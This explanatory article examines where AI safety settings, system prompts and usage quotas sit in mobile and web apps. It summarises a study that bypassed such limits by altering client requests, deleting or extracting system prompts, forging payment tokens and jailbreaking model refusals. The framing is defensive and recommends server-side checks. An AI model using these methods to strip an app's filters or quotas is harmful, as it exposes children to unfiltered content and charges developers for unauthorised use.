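# Trust boundaries when AI safety settings live in mobile and web app code

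## How an app reaches an AI model, and which parts the user controls

Many phone apps and websites now use a language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, for features such as drafting a travel itinerary or commenting on a diary entry. According to *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (2026), a survey of research on examining apps, mobile apps increasingly use such models to generate content, make recommendations and hold conversations. Large models need more computing power than a phone has, so the app usually sends the user's text over the internet to a company that runs the model, such as OpenAI or Google, and shows the reply. That company is the provider, and the app or web page on the user's device is the client.

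Developers limit the AI features in their apps to keep the model on the app's subject, prevent harmful content, and control what they pay for the model's use. In many apps, some or all of these limits are in the client code, which runs on the user's device. How well those client-side limits work depends on what passes between the app and the model, and on who can change it along the way.

### What one request carries

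Suppose a developer builds a homework helper for children. The developer sets the provider's content filters to strict, writes an instruction that limits the model to schoolwork, picks a cheap model, and gives each child 20 free questions a day. Real apps set similar limits. In *LM-Scout*, Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) examined 181 Android apps with language-model features and found that 139 limited the amount of use, 120 had some moderation of harmful content, and 46 restricted topics.

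Suppose a child types a question about fractions and taps send. In the simplest design, the app then builds a request containing the child's text and, in a chat, the earlier turns. The request also includes the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model. The child never sees this prompt, in which the developer instructs the model to help with schoolwork and decline everything else. The request specifies which model should answer, since providers sell several at different prices. It also includes the safety settings, which are adjustable thresholds that determine what the provider's filters block, and a length limit that caps the answer and therefore its cost.

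The remaining item is a credential, usually an API key. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes an API key as a unique string of letters and digits that identifies the authorised user and lets the provider monitor usage and manage billing. Anyone who has the key can use it. Keys also tend to last a long time, because they work until someone revokes them unless the developer set an expiry date. An access token does a similar job, but it normally expires by itself after a shorter time. A server issues it to a client, often in a format called a JSON Web Token (JWT). The same guide warns that some providers call an API key an "access token".

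The provider's servers check the credential and give the system prompt and the question to the named model. They apply the filters at the requested thresholds, cut the answer off if it reaches the length limit, and return the text. The provider then charges the account linked to the key. As Ibrahim and colleagues explain, the fee normally depends on the number and length of the queries, and the app's developer pays it, so the child is not charged.

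Nothing in a request like this shows who wrote it. If the phone's owner replaces the developer's system prompt, the new one arrives in the same field and looks like the developer's. The same is true of the model name, the thresholds and the length limit.

### Three ways to connect

The homework helper can call the provider directly. The app then needs the API key on the device, either built in or fetched while it runs, and the app's code writes every setting. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* warns developers never to put a key in a browser or mobile app, because malicious users can take it and make requests in the developer's name, which can lead to unexpected charges or expose account data. OpenAI says requests should always go through the developer's own server.

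A server of that kind is a proxy. The app sends the child's question to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards the request to the provider, and the answer returns by the same route. Some developers also run the model themselves, so they act as both proxy and provider. A proxy keeps the key with the developer, but the app may still control the settings. The proxy can insert the system prompt, fix the model name and set the thresholds, or it can just attach the key and pass along whatever the app sent. Ibrahim and colleagues found 24 apps in which the app itself added the system prompt and 58 in which a server did.

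The third arrangement is a managed gateway, a proxy that someone else builds and runs. The main example here is Firebase AI Logic, part of Firebase, Google's collection of ready-made services for app developers. It consists of code libraries that go into the app and a proxy service that, according to Firebase, sits between the client and Google's Gemini models and keeps the Gemini credential on the server. Until mid-2026 that credential was an ordinary API key. Since early July, according to Firebase's *FAQ and troubleshooting*, the gateway has used a Google-managed service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. An app on this gateway still contains a "Firebase API key", which connects the app to its Firebase project. Firebase considers this key safe to publish as long as the developer does not also give it permission to call Gemini directly.

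The gateway takes the credential off the phone automatically, but the settings stay in the app unless the developer moves them. In the sample code for the product's 2025 announcement, Firebase wrote both the model name and the prompt directly into the app. Since December 2025, developers have been able to use server prompt templates instead. Firebase (2026) presents these as a way to keep the system prompt, model choice and safety settings on its own servers, while the app refers to a template by name and supplies the input values. Templates are optional, so an app can use the gateway and still keep every safety threshold in client code.

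Developers still call models from the client mostly because a proxy takes work. Someone has to write it, secure it, pay for it and fix it when it goes down. Firebase promotes its gateway as access to Gemini "with no backend to build or maintain" (a backend is the developer's own server). It says thousands of apps already run this way in production, and its examples include a meal planner, an AI diary and a social app for creators. For a small team, this is a reasonable trade. Google and OpenAI both want the provider's credential kept off the device, but they differ on whether the developer must run the server that holds it.

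### The trust boundary

*CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, describes a trust boundary as a line through a program that separates untrusted data from data assumed to be trustworthy. Data may cross the line only after a check. For apps and servers, the trust boundary is the point past which a system must check what it receives, because another party could have altered it.

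For a phone app or a web page, security practice draws that line at the first server and assumes that everything on the device can be altered. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, states the premise in its standard for mobile apps: "Apps run on a user-controlled device". OWASP's *MASVS-RESILIENCE-2* goes on to say that without protection, it is relatively easy to run a modified version of an app, for example to get premium features without paying. An older OWASP document, *Technical Risks of Reverse Engineering and Unauthorized Code Modification*, explains that careful programming does not help here, because even code with no mistakes is on the adversary's phone, where the adversary can read and modify it. Web pages are if anything more open, since the browser has to download a page's code to run it.

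Researchers call this adversary the "man at the end", which *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (2023) defines as an attacker with full control over the system on which the software runs. Measures inside the app can slow this attacker down, and for some purposes the delay is worthwhile. But *Practical Android Software Protection in the Wild*, an article from the French security firm Quarkslab, reports that the field generally accepts that someone with enough time and motivation will get through.

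The assumption concerns what is possible on the device, so it holds even though nine-year-olds and most adults do not rewrite apps. One capable person can modify an app and distribute copies to others, and OWASP mentions altered versions that people upload to unofficial app stores. The problem is not limited to Android. Apple's June 2026 developer talk, *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), describes modified copies of an app that send valid-looking requests to the app's server, and one of its examples is falsified quiz submissions.

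Encryption does not stop a phone's owner from reading or changing the requests an app sends. Apps normally send requests over an encrypted connection, the kind that protects online banking, which keeps outsiders such as the operator of a café's wifi from reading or altering them. But the app has to compose each request in readable form before encrypting it, and it does so on the owner's device. Quarkslab draws the same conclusion about secrets inside the app, noting that an attacker who controls the device has no cryptography to break because the app must decrypt a key in order to use it.

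This kind of encryption also normally assures the app that it has reached the real server, but gives the server no evidence about the program at the other end. To get that evidence, a server can use attestation, which checks for signs that a request comes from the genuine app or an untampered device.

MITRE lists the resulting design error as a separate weakness, *CWE-602*, in which a server relies on the client to run a mechanism meant to protect the server. An attacker can defeat the mechanism by changing values after the check has run or by removing the check from the client. The remedy is for the server to repeat every security check the client makes. MITRE still considers client checks useful because they give honest users quick feedback and save the server a little work. They also help detect attacks, since a server that receives something the client should have stopped can tell that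 someone may be tampering. Greying out the homework helper's send button after the twentieth question is therefore good design for children who use the app as intended.

Another problem with the direct arrangement is that the provider cannot repeat the developer's checks. Its servers can confirm that the key is valid and the request is well formed, but they have no record of what this developer intended. A request for looser filters, a different system prompt or a more expensive model looks legitimate because another customer may have good reason to make it. Only a server that holds the developer's own choices can detect a departure from them or, better, write the settings itself and ignore what the client sent.

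### Who enforces the homework helper's limits

The strict filters run on the provider's servers, out of reach of the phone's owner, but they block at the threshold set in the request. The owner can change that threshold if the app calls the provider directly, uses Firebase AI Logic with the threshold in the app's code, or goes through a proxy that forwards settings without reading them. Having a proxy or a server prompt template set the threshold prevents this. The provider's core protections apply in every case, and no caller can adjust them.

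A user can override the app's choice of a cheap model in the same way. The provider runs whichever model the request names, if the account has access to it, and charges that model's price. Switching to the most expensive model doesn't harm children and may well get the user better answers, but the developer pays the bill.

The model enforces the schoolwork-only rule by following the system prompt, provided the prompt reaches it. If the app supplies the prompt, the phone's owner can delete or rewrite it. If a server supplies it, the owner cannot, but this limit is still weaker than the other two because the child's messages go to the same model and may persuade it to ignore the rule.

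No provider will count the 20 questions a day for the developer. When the app calls the provider directly, all the children share one key and one account, so the app has to keep each child's daily count on the phone, where the phone's owner can reset it. A proxy can keep the count instead if it can reliably tell one child from another.

Firebase AI Logic limits each user's requests per minute rather than per day. According to Firebase's *Rate limits and quotas*, the gateway allows each user 100 requests per minute by default, and every user of an app has the same limit. A phone that stayed just within the default around the clock could send 144,000 questions in a day. The developer can lower the limit, but even one question a minute adds up to 1,440 a day, and a child who asks a quick follow-up would then get an error message.

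## Content-filter thresholds and model names chosen by the app

Google runs content filters for its Gemini models at a strictness the caller chooses. Firebase's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes safety settings as the configuration "you define in your app code". The filters are classifiers, programs that sort content into categories.

Google offers Gemini to developers through two services, the Gemini Developer API and Google Cloud's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI). An app on Firebase AI Logic can use either, and their content filters differ in a few details.

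### Core protections and adjustable filters

According to Firebase, the always-on core protections cover severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Firebase also lists two fixed filters, one for child sexual abuse material and other prohibited content, and one that stops answers from exposing sensitive personal data such as national ID numbers. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes a fixed layer that covers child sexual abuse material and copyrighted content.

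Neither list includes a separate fixed filter for cyberattacks or weapons, so protection against those probably comes largely from the model's training. If so, that protection is less firm than the word "core" suggests. Google Cloud acknowledges that motivated attackers may still succeed with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its restrictions.

The adjustable filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Firebase's definition of dangerous content includes self-harm and illegal goods. In a children's app, these filters cover most of what would worry a parent, including bullying, slurs and sexual content about adults. Google's Developer API guide, *Safety settings*, adds a category for jailbreak prompts, which the caller can also switch on or off.

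On the Developer API, the filters check both the user's text and the model's answer. Google Cloud says its adjustable filters check only answers, although Firebase describes both checks without distinguishing between the services. When a filter blocks an answer, Google withholds the text and the app has to show its own message.

### What each threshold blocks

The filters rate content in each category as negligible, low, medium or high. The threshold is the rating at which Google starts to block.

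| Threshold | What Google blocks | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Block most | Content rated low, medium or high | Only content rated negligible |
| Block some | Content rated medium or high | Content rated negligible or low |
| Block few | Content rated high | Everything else |
| Block none | Nothing, but Google still returns its ratings | Everything |
| Off | Nothing, and Google returns no ratings | Everything |

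"Block none" is meant for developers who want to read the ratings and apply their own rules. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, not every Google Cloud customer can use it.

The Developer API rates content by how likely it is to be unsafe, regardless of severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader might well consider the second sentence more severe.

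Google Cloud gives content two scores in each category, one for probability and one for severity. In one of its sample results, an answer scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content, which counts as high, and 0.43 for severity, which counts as medium. The developer can have Google block content based on probability alone, or when either score is high enough. With the second option, "block few" stops highly severe content even if its probability is low.

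Google's documentation is inconsistent about which method applies when the developer chooses neither. The Google Cloud guide lists the combined method as the default, while the technical reference, Google Cloud's *SafetySetting*, lists probability alone. Developers on Google Cloud can avoid this ambiguity by setting the method explicitly.

The choice of method could affect ordinary schoolwork. Firebase's example of content with low probability and high severity is a medical or historical discussion that mentions violence. If a child asks about trench warfare, a filter set to "block some" might therefore allow the answer based on probability alone but block it when severity also counts. The homework helper uses "block most", where a low rating is enough to block the answer under either method. Google Cloud warns that the filters sometimes block harmless content and miss harmful content.

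### The default is now off

If a developer sets no threshold, no current Gemini model applies adjustable filtering. Google says the default is off for Gemini 2.5 and later on the Developer API, and Google Cloud gives the same default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later. Every model that Firebase lists as supporting safety settings is from one of those generations.

Some older documentation contradicts this. Firebase's *Understand and use safety settings*, an earlier guide that is still online, says the default is to block content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. That was accurate for earlier models. In September 2024, *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) announced that Google would not apply the filters by default to two new versions of Gemini 1.5, so that developers could choose their own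 configuration. For a time, the default depended on the model. An intermediate version of Google's guide listed "block none" for newer stable models and "block some" for the others. Google Cloud's current guide still has a code sample that labels "block some" as the default, although the main text says the default is "off".

Google leaves the filters off by default because it considers the model's own behaviour safe enough for most uses. That may be true of many apps, but the change makes leaving out a setting more serious than it used to be. According to Google's *Generating content*, the default applies to any category the request omits. The sample code in Firebase's current guide sets thresholds only for harassment and hate speech. A developer who copied it unchanged into the homework helper would have no adjustable filter for sexual or dangerous content.

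The same thing happens if someone modifies the app so that it no longer sends a threshold. With the earlier models, such an app still got moderate filtering, but now it gets none. The old default mainly protected developers from their own mistakes. It did little to stop deliberate tampering, because a person who could remove the setting could usually loosen it instead.

### Settings for generated images

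Google's dedicated image models, Imagen, had their own safety settings. Firebase's *ImagenSafetySettings interface* describes two of them, one for how aggressively Google filtered sensitive content and one for whether pictures could show people or faces. The second could be set to block all people, allow adults or allow everyone.

Google scheduled the Imagen models to shut down starting as early as 17 August 2026. Firebase's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* directs developers to Gemini image models, which use the ordinary Gemini safety settings. Imagen's setting for people has no replacement in Firebase, and the new models allow pictures of people by default. If the homework helper had a drawing feature that excluded people, its developer would have to write that rule into the system prompt or check the finished pictures. Google Cloud still lists an error code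 for people or faces that a request's settings don't allow, so the option may survive outside Firebase.

Google Cloud also distinguishes between a filter that blocks a picture and a model that refuses to make one. A refusal usually comes back as an ordinary text reply. In a Google developer forum post, *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, TKR_Josh complained of such refusals with every adjustable filter off. This single report is consistent with Google Cloud's description, in which the model can refuse regardless of the filters.

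### What the model name controls

The model name in a request affects the developer's bill and determines what the model can do. Firebase's list of supported Gemini models runs from the small Flash-Lite to Gemini 4 Argon and includes several that generate images. A user could probably turn a text-only homework helper into an image generator by changing the model name and some other parts of the request.

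The Firebase gateway does little to restrict an app to the model its developer chose. Firebase wrote in *Allow access to Gemini preview models*, a thread on its feedback site from the Gemini 1.5 period, that it was "not actively filtering out models". It does block some models for apps that don't use App Check, its service for recognising requests from the genuine app.

Google keeps releasing new models and shutting down old ones, and many users are slow to update their apps, so developers often need to change the model name without relying on an app update. Firebase's *Remotely change the model name in your app* recommends the Remote Config service for this. The developer enters the name in Firebase's console, and each copy of the app fetches it and uses it in requests. The guide's Japanese edition, *アプリでモデル名をリモートで変更する*, adds that Remote Config can supply safety settings, system instructions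 and limits on answer length.

Remote Config doesn't move the trust boundary. Firebase's servers send the setting to the phone, and the app then includes it in a request to Google. The phone's owner can replace the setting before it reaches Google, just as if the developer had written it into the app. A server prompt template avoids this because the settings stay on Firebase's servers.

Changing the model can also change the filters. Google Cloud says that it doesn't version its adjustable filters separately, and that it leaves the filter for a released model version alone but may update it for the next one. A developer who posts as ChrisMICDUP on Google Cloud's community forum described what looks like an example. A message containing obscenities and a death threat was rated high for harassment and dangerous content on one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the next version, with the same code,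 it was rated low for harassment and negligible for dangerous content. The "Block some" setting would have blocked the message on the older version but not on the newer one. Someone replied that a filter update was probably the cause, but nobody in the exchange confirmed it. Even so, a developer who has tested a threshold on one model can't assume that it works the same way on another.

### The homework helper with altered settings

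Suppose the homework helper's developer chose "block most" in all four categories and a cheap Flash-Lite model, and the app sends both choices with each request. The table shows what happens if Google receives different values.

| What reaches Google | What changes | What the core protections still stop | What the model's training still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Block few" | Content rated low or medium now gets through in all four categories | Child sexual abuse material and exposure of sensitive personal data | Refuses many harmful requests, though a persistent user may get round it |
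| "Off", or no threshold | The four filters block nothing, and the app gets no ratings to check | The same | The same, but it is now the main barrier to hate speech, harassment, adult sexual content and most dangerous advice |
| A more expensive model | The developer pays more per answer, and the answers may be better | The same | Refuses what the new model's training covers, which the developer may never have tested |
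| An older model | Answers may be worse, and "block most" may catch different content | The same | May refuse more or less than the model the developer chose |

A changed threshold affects only the requests sent with it. If one teenager alters the app, the other children still have strict filters, unless the teenager shares the altered copy with them.

Someone who loosens the filters can usually remove the schoolwork-only instruction too. Google Cloud considers the adjustable filters robust against jailbreaks because they work independently of the model. Once they are off, the fixed filters remain, but most of the protection depends on the model, which users can try to jailbreak. Google Cloud recommends this setup only when a developer expects no malicious input, and few public apps meet that condition.

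### Filters set outside the request

Other arrangements leave the caller less choice. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, where the customer normally sets the filters in its own account. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* explains that, in the classic version of the Foundry portal, the customer attaches a filter configuration to a deployment, which is a model the customer has set up for its own use. Requests to that deployment get those filters without having to specify them.

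Azure's default is also stricter than Google's. It blocks content of medium or high severity in four categories (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm), in both prompts and answers. Any customer can move the threshold up or down, but turning a filter off requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" can apply, and Microsoft is not currently accepting new ones. If the homework helper ran on Azure, removing the filter setting from a request would leave the deployment's filters in place.

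On Azure, a request can still name a different filter configuration, which overrides the deployment's for that request. Azure returns an error if the named configuration doesn't already exist. A user who altered the homework helper's requests could get looser filters only if a looser configuration were available, perhaps one the developer had made for testing. On Gemini, a caller can ask for "off" without any setup by the developer.

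Google Cloud offers a comparable paid service, Model Armor, that screens prompts and answers. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a project's owner can set a minimum level of screening that applies even when a request doesn't specify it. The minimum also applies to apps that reach the Agent Platform through Firebase AI Logic. If a request includes its own Gemini thresholds, Google runs both checks and applies the stricter result, so loosening the threshold on the phone would not lower the minimum.

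When an owner turns on the Model Armor integration from the command line, it only logs violations until the owner switches it to blocking. As on Azure, a request can name another screening template from the same project, and that template overrides the minimum. The integration doesn't screen uploaded documents such as PDFs. If Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error, Google processes the request without screening it.

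OpenAI's moderation service, by contrast, scores content without blocking it. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free classifier that gives text a score between 0 and 1 in each of 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and sexual content involving minors. A developer can send content to the classifier separately or request scores along with a generated answer. In the second case, the model still produces its answer, and OpenAI advises checking the scores before showing the answer to the user.

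OpenAI treats the moderation scores as signals for the developer's own policy, so the moderation service has no blocking threshold for a caller to loosen. Any blocking is done by the code that reads the scores, which would be on the child's phone if the homework helper called OpenAI directly.

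## Instructions, moderation checks and usage limits enforced inside the app

In their study of Android apps, Ibrahim and colleagues found one that filtered content on the phone in this way. The app, which they call WritingApp, helps people with creative writing. It sent each user's text to a separate moderation model, then forwarded the text to the language model if it passed or showed an error message if it didn't. The moderation model worked, but the language model's server had no way to verify that text had been moderated, so a person could skip the check by sending text straight to that server.

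MITRE illustrates the same mistake with a program that changes a customer's address. The client logs the user in and then sends the change, but the server doesn't check that the sender has logged in. An attacker who deletes the login step from the client can change the address without a password.

Developers write moderation checks and other limits themselves, in addition to any filters the provider offers. The Android study shows how well these limits worked in real apps.

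### How the researchers tested the apps

Ibrahim and colleagues studied whether an outside attacker could get unrestricted use of the model behind an app. This meant asking it about any topic, without usage limits, and reading confidential information the developer had given it. They assumed the attacker could take the app apart, alter it, and read and change the data it sent.

The researchers first examined 181 apps by hand, which they found through news reports, keyword searches of Google's app store, and a classifier that picked out likely apps from their descriptions. They sorted the limits into four kinds. Quota limits cap how much each person can use the model, including the number and length of questions and answers. Topic limits keep the model on the app's subject. Moderation blocks harmful content. Protection of proprietary information keeps users from seeing the system prompt and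 other confidential data.

To identify each app's limits, the researchers questioned its model, looked at its screens and studied its traffic. They then tried to bypass each limit. In 127 of the 181 apps (70%), at least one limit could be bypassed.

The study separates limits on the model from limits in the surrounding software. The second category includes software on both the phone and the developer's server, which are on opposite sides of the trust boundary. The table regroups the main results by what had to enforce each limit.

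| Limit | What enforced it | Apps with the limit | Apps where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum answer length, sent as a setting | The app | 13 | 13 |
| Long answers cut short on the screen | The app | 6 | 6 |
| Length of the user's question | The app in 63, the server in 5 | 68 | 63 |
| Privacy of a system prompt that the app supplies | The app | 24 | 22 |
| Payment after some free use | The app or the server | 115 | 95 |
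| Separate moderation model | The app, in the 4 that failed | 8 | 4 |
| Answer length, written into the system prompt | The model, in some cases with a prompt from the app | 52 | 27 |
| Topic | Almost always the model | 46 | 28 |
| Privacy of a system prompt that a server supplies | The model | 58 | 34 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | The model | 120 | 98 |

### Limits that ran on the phone

The cap on question length failed in 63 apps because only the text box on the screen enforced it, and the phone's owner could remove that check. In the other five, the developer's server checked the length, which the phone's owner could not prevent, and the researchers could not get a longer question through.

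Long questions cost the developer more and give an attacker room for jailbreak prompts. Some of the researchers' jailbreak prompts were too long for the app's text box, so they had to bypass the length limit first. They got past one shopping app's moderation this way. A weak limit on the phone can therefore help an attacker defeat a protection that runs elsewhere.

Limits on answer length could also be bypassed. Thirteen apps sent the maximum length along with each question, and the researchers could raise it in all 13. Another six showed only part of a long answer and sold the rest as a premium feature, but the server had already sent the whole answer to the phone, where the researchers could read it. The developers of those six apps had paid for the full answer anyway, so a dishonest user would deprive them of a sale without adding to their expenses.

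Apps that supplied their own system prompt had to send it with the user's question, so the phone's owner could read it. The researchers recovered the prompt in 22 of 24 such apps. The other two ran a small model on the phone. *Mind your key* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in iPhone apps, where 28 of the 54 that sent a provider's key in readable form also sent their system prompt.

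Ibrahim and colleagues found embarrassing instructions in some of the prompts, including instructions to leave out results related to a company's competitors. Two apps instructed the model to pose as a more advanced version. One of these claimed to run on GPT-4, but its requests specified the cheaper GPT-3.5.

Still, reading the prompt is probably a smaller problem than deleting it. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret, since users can work out most of its rules by watching how the model responds. But someone who can read an app-supplied prompt can also delete it. One art app's prompt limited answers to 100 words, and the researchers removed that instruction before it reached the model.

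Separate moderation models failed in four of the eight apps that used them. In all four, as in WritingApp, the app received the verdict and decided whether to forward the text. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest having the developer's server act on the verdict instead, which requires no change to the moderation model.

These results fit the rule that a check works only where the user cannot remove it, though the rule matters more for some limits than for others. In the homework helper, moderation mainly protects the child, who usually has no reason to remove it, so even a check on the phone will help most children. The limit of 20 free questions protects the developer, and the user gains by removing it. Phone-based moderation is a poorer choice for an app open to adults, some of whom may want the content it blocks.

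### Payment limits

In 95 of 115 apps, the researchers could get past the payment limits and ask more free questions than the app allowed. They found several causes.

Some apps counted questions on the phone. Others counted them on a server, which gave each guest a pass for a few free questions. The researchers repeatedly signed up as new guests and got a new pass each time. Another 11 apps exposed the credential for the provider, so a user could bypass the developer's counting.

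A more elaborate design also failed. ChatApp2 (another pseudonym from the study) allowed five free questions and then charged $10 a week. Its server accepted a question only with a matching token, which the app calculated from the question's text. After five questions, the app stopped making tokens for users who hadn't paid, but the code that made them was still on the phone, and the researchers used it to make more. A token that matched its question didn't prove that the user had paid, because only the app checked for payment. In all, 25 apps used complex cryptography of this general kind, and the researchers got unrestricted access to 11 of them by using the apps' own code.

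The guest passes show that a server's count helps only if the server can distinguish returning guests from new ones. A child could get past the homework helper's limit of 20 questions a day by reinstalling the app, if the server then counted the child as a new user.

The figure of 95 may be somewhat high. The researchers went only slightly over each app's free limit to avoid running up developers' bills. One developer later told them that the server deliberately allowed more free questions than the app advertised, because the company was experimenting with the number. A test that stops just past the advertised limit can't distinguish such an app from one with no server limit. Apps that counted questions on the phone or kept issuing guest passes had a real flaw, but the paper doesn't break the 95 down by cause.

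### Limits that depend on the model

The highest count in the table, 98 of 120 apps, is for the model's refusal of harmful requests. The researchers asked each app's model two harmful questions and counted the app as moderated if the model refused either. They then tried jailbreaks, some from a public website and some of their own.

These failures are not evidence about client code, because the refusals came mainly from the provider's own safeguards. Most of the apps relied on OpenAI. A jailbreak is text that a user types, so the same one would probably have worked in an app whose developer kept every setting on a server.

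The result is also old, since the study appeared in May 2025 and covers only models from that month or earlier. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Claude API*, in June 2026 Anthropic retired two Claude models with May 2025 dates in their version names. New tests are needed to show how easily today's models can be jailbroken.

Topic limits failed in 28 of 46 apps, and again the cause was usually the model. A travel app had instructions to answer only travel questions, but its model gave a brownie recipe when asked directly. It refused to write a computer program until the researchers made the request sound related to travel.

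Only four apps restricted the topic through their design, for instance by having users choose from a list. One of them taught programming and had no text box. It sent the model a student's code, the exercise and the error message in separate fields, and its server rejected anything that didn't follow this structure. This check worked, but it only confirmed that the fields were there, so the researchers could put unrelated text in them. The model refused at first but complied after a jailbreak. Checking a request's structure on the server limits what an attacker can do, but the content still has to be checked too.

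A phone's owner could not access the system prompts that came from a server, so the researchers asked the models to reveal them and obtained 34 of 58. A few of the 34 may not be exact, because models sometimes make things up and the researchers had no access to the developers' originals. Two apps kept their prompts in files behind a login, but the researchers did not need to log in because the model could read the files and output their contents.

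Prompts leaked from 59% of the apps where a server supplied them, compared with 92% where the app did. Keeping a prompt on a server therefore makes it only moderately more private, at least with the models of the time. It does much more to keep the prompt in force, because a user who learns the wording still can't delete it.

Instructions about answer length are harder to classify. They failed in 27 of 52 apps, sometimes because the app supplied the instruction and the researchers removed it, and sometimes because the model ignored it when a user asked for a longer answer. The paper gives examples of both causes but doesn't count them separately, so the total of 27 can't be used as evidence for either one.

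OWASP recommends enforcing important limits outside the model, in a predictable, auditable system. *LLM07:2025* gives the example of a banking chatbot whose system prompt sets a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If the bank relies on the chatbot to apply the limit, a customer may be able to prompt it to make a larger transfer. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) takes the same view of apps that act on a model's output, because a rule in the app's own logic doesn't depend on the model following instructions. That logic would also have to run on a server to prevent the phone's owner from bypassing the rule.

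A spending limit is easy to enforce this way because it is a number. A rule like "only schoolwork" requires judgment, and any program that applies it will make some mistakes. The homework helper's developer could have a second model on the server check each answer before the child sees it, but this would cost more and sometimes block answers to legitimate questions.

### What the 70% figure covers

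The headline count of 127 apps includes both failures of the trust boundary and failures of the model. An app counts if a jailbreak worked on it, even if the developer had put everything else in the right place. The paper doesn't report how many apps would remain if jailbreaks were excluded.

The payment weaknesses don't depend on what the model is willing to say, so they give a minimum for how many apps had a problem that no improvement in the models would fix. They were found in 95 apps, or 52% of the sample. Ibrahim and colleagues also report that 75% of their attacks could cost the developer money directly. This is probably the same group, since 95 is 75% of 127. Even after some allowance for generous server limits, the minimum seems to be roughly half the apps.

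The researchers did not try to defeat defences that would have taken serious effort. They skipped 12 apps that required payment and 11 that tried to detect tampering. They partly analysed ten apps that accept connections only from servers whose certificates they recognise, and four with heavily disguised code. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 23 skipped apps are among the 181. If they are, some may have had weaknesses that nobody looked for, which would make 70% too low. If they aren't, the sample leans towards poorly defended apps, and 70% may be too high for AI apps in general.

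The sample wasn't random either, because searches for words such as "chatbot" favour apps built around a model over those that add one to an existing product. Some of the apps were no longer in the store, but the servers behind two of them still responded to questions, and the developers were presumably still paying to run them.

### The automated scan

The researchers then built a scanner to find weaknesses automatically and ran it on 2,950 apps. Each app had at least 1,000 installs and a recent update, and the classifier had judged from its description that it used a language model. The scanner gained unrestricted access in 120 of them.

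The scanner first searched each app's code for a working credential. If that failed, it ran the app on a real phone, where a language model operated the screens, found the AI feature and asked it for three capital cities. The scanner then tried to get the same answer without the app, and counted a success only if the right capitals came back.

About three in five of the successes involved an exposed key. Most of the rest came from sign-in systems that issued limited passes and replaced them when they ran out, similar to the guest passes in the manual study. The scanner also tried jailbreaks, which worked in 46 apps.

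The scanner's 4% success rate is not directly comparable to the manual study's 70%. The manual study counted an app as failing if any one limit failed, while the scanner had to reach the model without using the app at all. Some of the 2,950 apps may not have had an AI feature, since the classifier used only their descriptions. Most of the scanner's failures happened because it never reached the screen where the app sends requests to its model. When people did that step for it in 40 apps, the scanner succeeded in 18 more.

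The count of 120 apps is therefore a minimum. The scanner used GPT-4-generation models to navigate, and current models would probably get further.

Ibrahim and colleagues worried that dishonest developers would build their own apps on a model that someone else was paying for, though they had not seen it happen. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since documented 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to AI services for other programs, although these mostly draw on large services such as DeepSeek and ChatGPT.

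### Why developers put the limits in the app

Ibrahim and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses to the tools and instructions developers had, some of which came from the companies selling access to the models.

Tappa makes a software kit for phone keyboards that includes a language model. A single API key covered all of the kit's services, most of which needed little protection, and Tappa's sample code put that key in the app. Developers copied the sample, apparently without realising that the key also gave access to the language model. The scanner got into all 22 keyboard apps that used the kit.

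Providers had also published little for mobile developers. Anthropic offered a kit for Java, a language common on Android, but none for Android itself. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Anthropic told developers in the kit's instructions to put the key in their code. That can be safe on a company's own server but not on a phone. The scanner found two apps built this way. Third parties published their own examples, some of them just as unsafe.

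The researchers also suspect that developers rushed, since many of the apps were new and their developers wanted to profit from the surge of interest in AI. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

Developers now have better guidance, at least about keys. Anthropic's *TypeScript SDK* documentation says this web-programming kit doesn't run in browsers by default, to avoid exposing credentials, and doesn't support React Native, a popular way to build phone apps. Android Developers' *Insecure API usage* describes keeping a fixed key on a server and connecting the app through a proxy, and says that verifying the app is one of the hardest parts. A developer who follows all this advice can still leave the question count, the length limit and the system prompt on the phone.

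### Replies, repairs and recommendations

The researchers wrote to every developer whose app or server had failed to enforce a limit. When only the model had failed to do so, they wrote only to developers who ran their own model. Many developers didn't answer, and others considered the problem insignificant. One who had overlooked the email got in touch months later, after an attack had cost them money. Another said that their app used Firebase's ready-made connection to Google's models and that they couldn't change how it behaved. This developer suggested reporting the problem to Firebase, promised to add protections of their own, and offered the researchers a permanent membership.

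By the time the paper came out, developers had improved the security of 16 apps. Repairs were also slow in the iPhone study. Gao and colleagues retested the vulnerable apps three months after the developers learned of the problem and found that 28% had been fixed.

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend moving the limits to the developer's server, which should add the system prompt, set the maximum answer length, measure the question's length, and cut long answers before sending them to the phone. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* advises strict limits on input size, along with rate limits and a quota for each user. This risk rose from tenth place to sixth in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language-model apps, according to the security company Invicti.

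MITRE also notes that a programmer is less likely to forget a check in one part of the system if the server handles trust in one central place. Suppose the homework helper's developer adds a feature that explains photos of worksheets. The feature needs its own question count, length limit and moderation if it has its own route to the model, but it gets them automatically if all requests pass through the same server code.

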